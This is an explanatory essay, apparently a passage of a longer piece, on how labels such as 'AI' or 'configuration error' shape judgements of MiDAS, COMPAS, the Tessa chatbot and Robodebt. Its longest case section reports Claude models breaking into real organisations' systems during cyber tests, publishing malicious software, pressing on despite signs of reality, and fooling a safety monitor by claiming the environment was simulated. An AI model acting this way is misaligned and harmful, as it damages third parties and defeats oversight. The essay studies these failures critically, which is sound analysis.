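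Readable rules did help someone see the problem. *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a 2021 ruling by the Eastern District of Michigan, quotes Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency, who testified that he had recommended against the decision trees for fraud and that nobody heeded him. The agency's director testified that, apart from an occasional hiccup, the system "did what we thought it was to do". The agency switched off automated fraud findings in August 2015, and that November the US Department of Labor formally found that the automated findings had violated federal regulations. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024. Hand-written rules are said to be easier to check, and this was true of MiDAS, but the people in charge didn't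 act on what Geskey found.

The wrong label can also lead an investigator to look for the wrong cause. The Law Blogger's *Machine Learning Fail Leads to a Pair of Landmark Cases in Michigan* (2023) calls MiDAS a machine learning tool. An investigator who believed that would look for biased training data, and would find no flaw in the data to explain why MiDAS treated silence as fraud.

### "It is more advanced than a simple rule"

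American courts have used COMPAS, a commercial risk score, to help judge whether a defendant is likely to be arrested again. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that COMPAS has assessed more than a million people since 1998. Its formula is a trade secret and its questionnaire has 137 items, so people may naturally assume that it picks up something a simple formula would miss.

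In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with a linear classifier that used two features, age and number of previous convictions. They used records of about 7,200 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and counted a prediction as correct if it matched whether the person was arrested again within two years. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time and the linear classifier about 67%.

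A classifier of this kind is small enough to work out by hand. With invented weights, it might compute

*z* = 1 − 0.05 × age + 0.2 × convictions

and predict a new arrest if *z* is above 0. A 20-year-old with one conviction gets 0.2, so the prediction is yes. A 45-year-old with three gets −0.65, so the prediction is no. The two-feature classifier also matched COMPAS in its bias, with more false alarms for Black defendants than for white ones.

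Dressel and Farid also asked people recruited online to make predictions from a short description of each defendant. According to course slides from the University of Toronto, these untrained people were right 62% of the time, and 67% when several voted on each defendant.

COMPAS's developer replied that the risk score uses only six inputs, and that the rest of the questionnaire assesses what help a person needs. That is a fair correction to the claim that the score weighs 137 facts, though it also makes the score sound less advanced. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues criticised Dressel and Farid's comparison of people with COMPAS because participants learned after each answer whether they were right, which judges rarely do. When Lin and colleagues withheld that feedback, or gave people more information, statistical models did better than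 people. This weakens the claim that untrained people match COMPAS, but not the result for the two-feature classifier.

The data also included too many people who were arrested again. Matias Barenstein showed in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) that this error, made by the journalists who assembled the data, raised the two-year rearrest rate from 36% to 45%. He found that correcting it has little effect on COMPAS's accuracy. But the correction makes that accuracy much less impressive, because someone who predicts that nobody will be arrested again is right 64% of the time in the corrected data, up from 55% in the published data and almost as often as COMPAS. The scores still rank people better than chance, but accuracy alone hardly shows it.

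The best defence of COMPAS is that new arrests are hard to predict and no method has done much better with this information. Dressel and Farid's results support that. But anyone who makes this defence can't also claim that complexity made the score better. Complexity helps in some tasks, such as chess, where Stockfish's developers measured the gain by playing versions with and without a trained network against each other. A seller who calls a product advanced without such a comparison may not be lying, as sellers do in AI washing, but gives buyers no reason to prefer it to a linear classifier with two features.

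### "It was tested"

Tessa was a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. Researchers including Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, developed its content, and a company now called Cass ran it. In the version the researchers studied, the program chose among replies that people had written in advance.

In a randomised trial, *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022), Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to either the chatbot or a waiting list. After three months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen by about 0.2 standard deviations more in the chatbot group, a small effect, and the difference was similar after six months. The women who used the chatbot were also more likely to remain free of a clinical eating disorder.

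The rule-based version also had weaknesses. Chan and colleagues' separate study of users' conversations, *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (2022), found that it responded poorly to remarks its designers had not anticipated and sometimes answered harmful statements with praise.

In 2022 Cass upgraded its system and added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, which composes new text. In March 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), which offered Tessa to the public, announced it would close its telephone helpline. At the end of May the activist Sharon Maxwell published replies in which Tessa gave weight-loss advice, including cutting calories, which can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA took the chatbot offline the next day. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told NPR that the contract allowed the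 change. NEDA said nobody had told it about the change and it would not have approved it.

The trial was sound, but the replies it tested were not the ones that caused the trouble. It therefore provides little evidence about the chatbot that people were using in 2023, which had the same name and probably much of the same script but could now produce sentences that nobody had read before a user did.

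The trial would have been weak evidence against rare harm even if the chatbot had not changed. It measured average changes in concerns, not the worst reply anyone received, and the chatbot group had 352 women. If one user in 1,000 received dangerous advice, there would be a 70% chance that nobody in a group that size did. Testing the new feature would have required people to try to provoke bad replies, because ordinary use reveals them slowly.

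A change plan like those the FDA authorises for medical devices could have allowed new scripted replies after a review but required a new study before anyone added generated replies.

### "The AI did it" and "it was only a configuration error"

After an accident, saying "the AI did it" can take attention away from the people who built and connected the system, while calling it "only a configuration error" can obscure what the trained model did once it was connected. Anthropic's account of a group of accidents in 2026 shifted from one of these explanations towards the other within two months.

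Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during tests. The company found the cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to retrieve secret information from another computer. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the tests. Irregular told Axios that its own investigation was continuing (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

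In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment. A harness is the ordinary software around a model. The models had been told that nothing was real, so they were arguably reasonable to treat what they found as part of the exercise.

In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and withdrew part of this defence. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their stated beliefs. Its assessment makes it possible to separate the parts of the system.

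| Part | Where it came from | Its role in the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Internet connection | People at Anthropic and Irregular set it up | It was open when it should have been closed |
| Prompt | People wrote it | It wrongly ruled out internet access and did not state which systems were off limits |
| Misuse filters | Anthropic trained them and switched them off for the tests | They would have blocked the attacks |
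| Claude models | Training | They attacked real systems and often discounted signs that the systems were real |

The harm could not have happened without the open connection, and Anthropic believes isolated tests would have prevented it. To find out how much the models contributed, researchers restarted them from points in the recorded runs and changed the evidence they were given. Most of the surroundings stayed the same, so a difference in behaviour came from the change.

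The models reacted differently. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5, which had published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, mostly carried on as the evidence of a real environment became clearer, and stopped only when it was unambiguous. An internal research model had stopped by itself in the original run, which looked encouraging in July, but it continued on most of the restarts.

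Anthropic also ran several models 150 times each through a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 12%. A configuration error can't explain differences between models in the same kind of test. The absolute rates are less informative, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models were right when they concluded that the environment was simulated.

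A case from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is stronger evidence against the configuration defence because it involved no configuration error. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

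People decided how to train the model, so calling this its fault leaves their decisions unexamined. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on tasks meant to teach it to respect boundaries, such as impossible tasks where the only rewarded response was to accept failure. The company released the other version, partly because employees found it more usable. It now considers removing those tasks a mistake that probably made the model worse, though it has not found a single root cause.

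A description can mislead a safety system as well as a person. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, itself a language model, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that the environment was a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

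Anthropic has an interest in how people judge its models, although the September assessment is more critical of them than the July one. METR, an evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) already blamed both operational security and the models' behaviour, which is the best-supported conclusion so far.

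### How the word changes people's judgement

People might make these mistakes less often if they judged a system the same way whether it was called an "algorithm", a "computer program" or "artificial intelligence". Markus Langer and colleagues tested whether such terms affect people's judgments in a 2022 paper whose title begins *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*. They gave different groups of lay people different terms for systems that make or support decisions. One experiment, with 397 participants, concerned the properties people associate with each term, and the other, with 622, concerned systems in particular uses.

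The term used for a system changed how people judged it, including how complex they thought it was and how much they trusted it. Langer and colleagues pointed out that someone could choose a term to influence an audience. They also warned that studies of public trust in "algorithms" and in "AI" may have different results merely because they used different words.

The experiments do not show that regulators, judges or engineers respond in the same way, and experts who can look inside a system have less need to rely on its name. But many of the people who decide whether to buy, use or challenge a system are lay people who cannot look inside it. Robodebt's underlying calculation was division, but its name suggests a robot, and the government's name for an early version, the "Online Compliance Intervention", suggests a routine form.

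### What to ask instead

Who can find a fault depends on where the behaviour came from. Finding the fault in Robodebt took someone who knew social security law, and in MiDAS it took someone who could read the logic trees. In Mythos 5 it took people who could rerun the model and examine its training. In a mixed system, the source of the behaviour has to be traced for each part, since it was different for the internet connection and the model.

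A useful answer about testing includes the version tested, the people or cases it was tested on, the outcome measured, and a comparison with something simpler. Tessa's trial had a clear outcome but tested an earlier version. People could compare COMPAS scores with outcomes, but courts used the scores for years before two researchers publicised how little they improved on a prediction from two features.

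A system can change because someone else changes it. None of these cases involved a model that kept learning from its users, but Tessa changed because a company upgraded its software, and the organisation whose name was on the service says it did not know about the upgrade. A buyer who asks only whether a product "learns" would miss this kind of change.

How much the other answers matter depends on what a system controls. The AI Act's guidelines can leave out a shop's sales forecast without harm. Robodebt was also essentially an average, but it controlled debts. The Act lists reclaiming public benefits as a high-risk use, yet a program that did so by averaging alone would probably be too simple for the Act to cover. MiDAS could cause people to lose wages and tax refunds, and an open connection let a language model reach other people's computers. In each case, someone could have limited what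 the system could do before settling whether it was AI, for example by requiring a person to establish intent before a finding of fraud, or by closing the connection.
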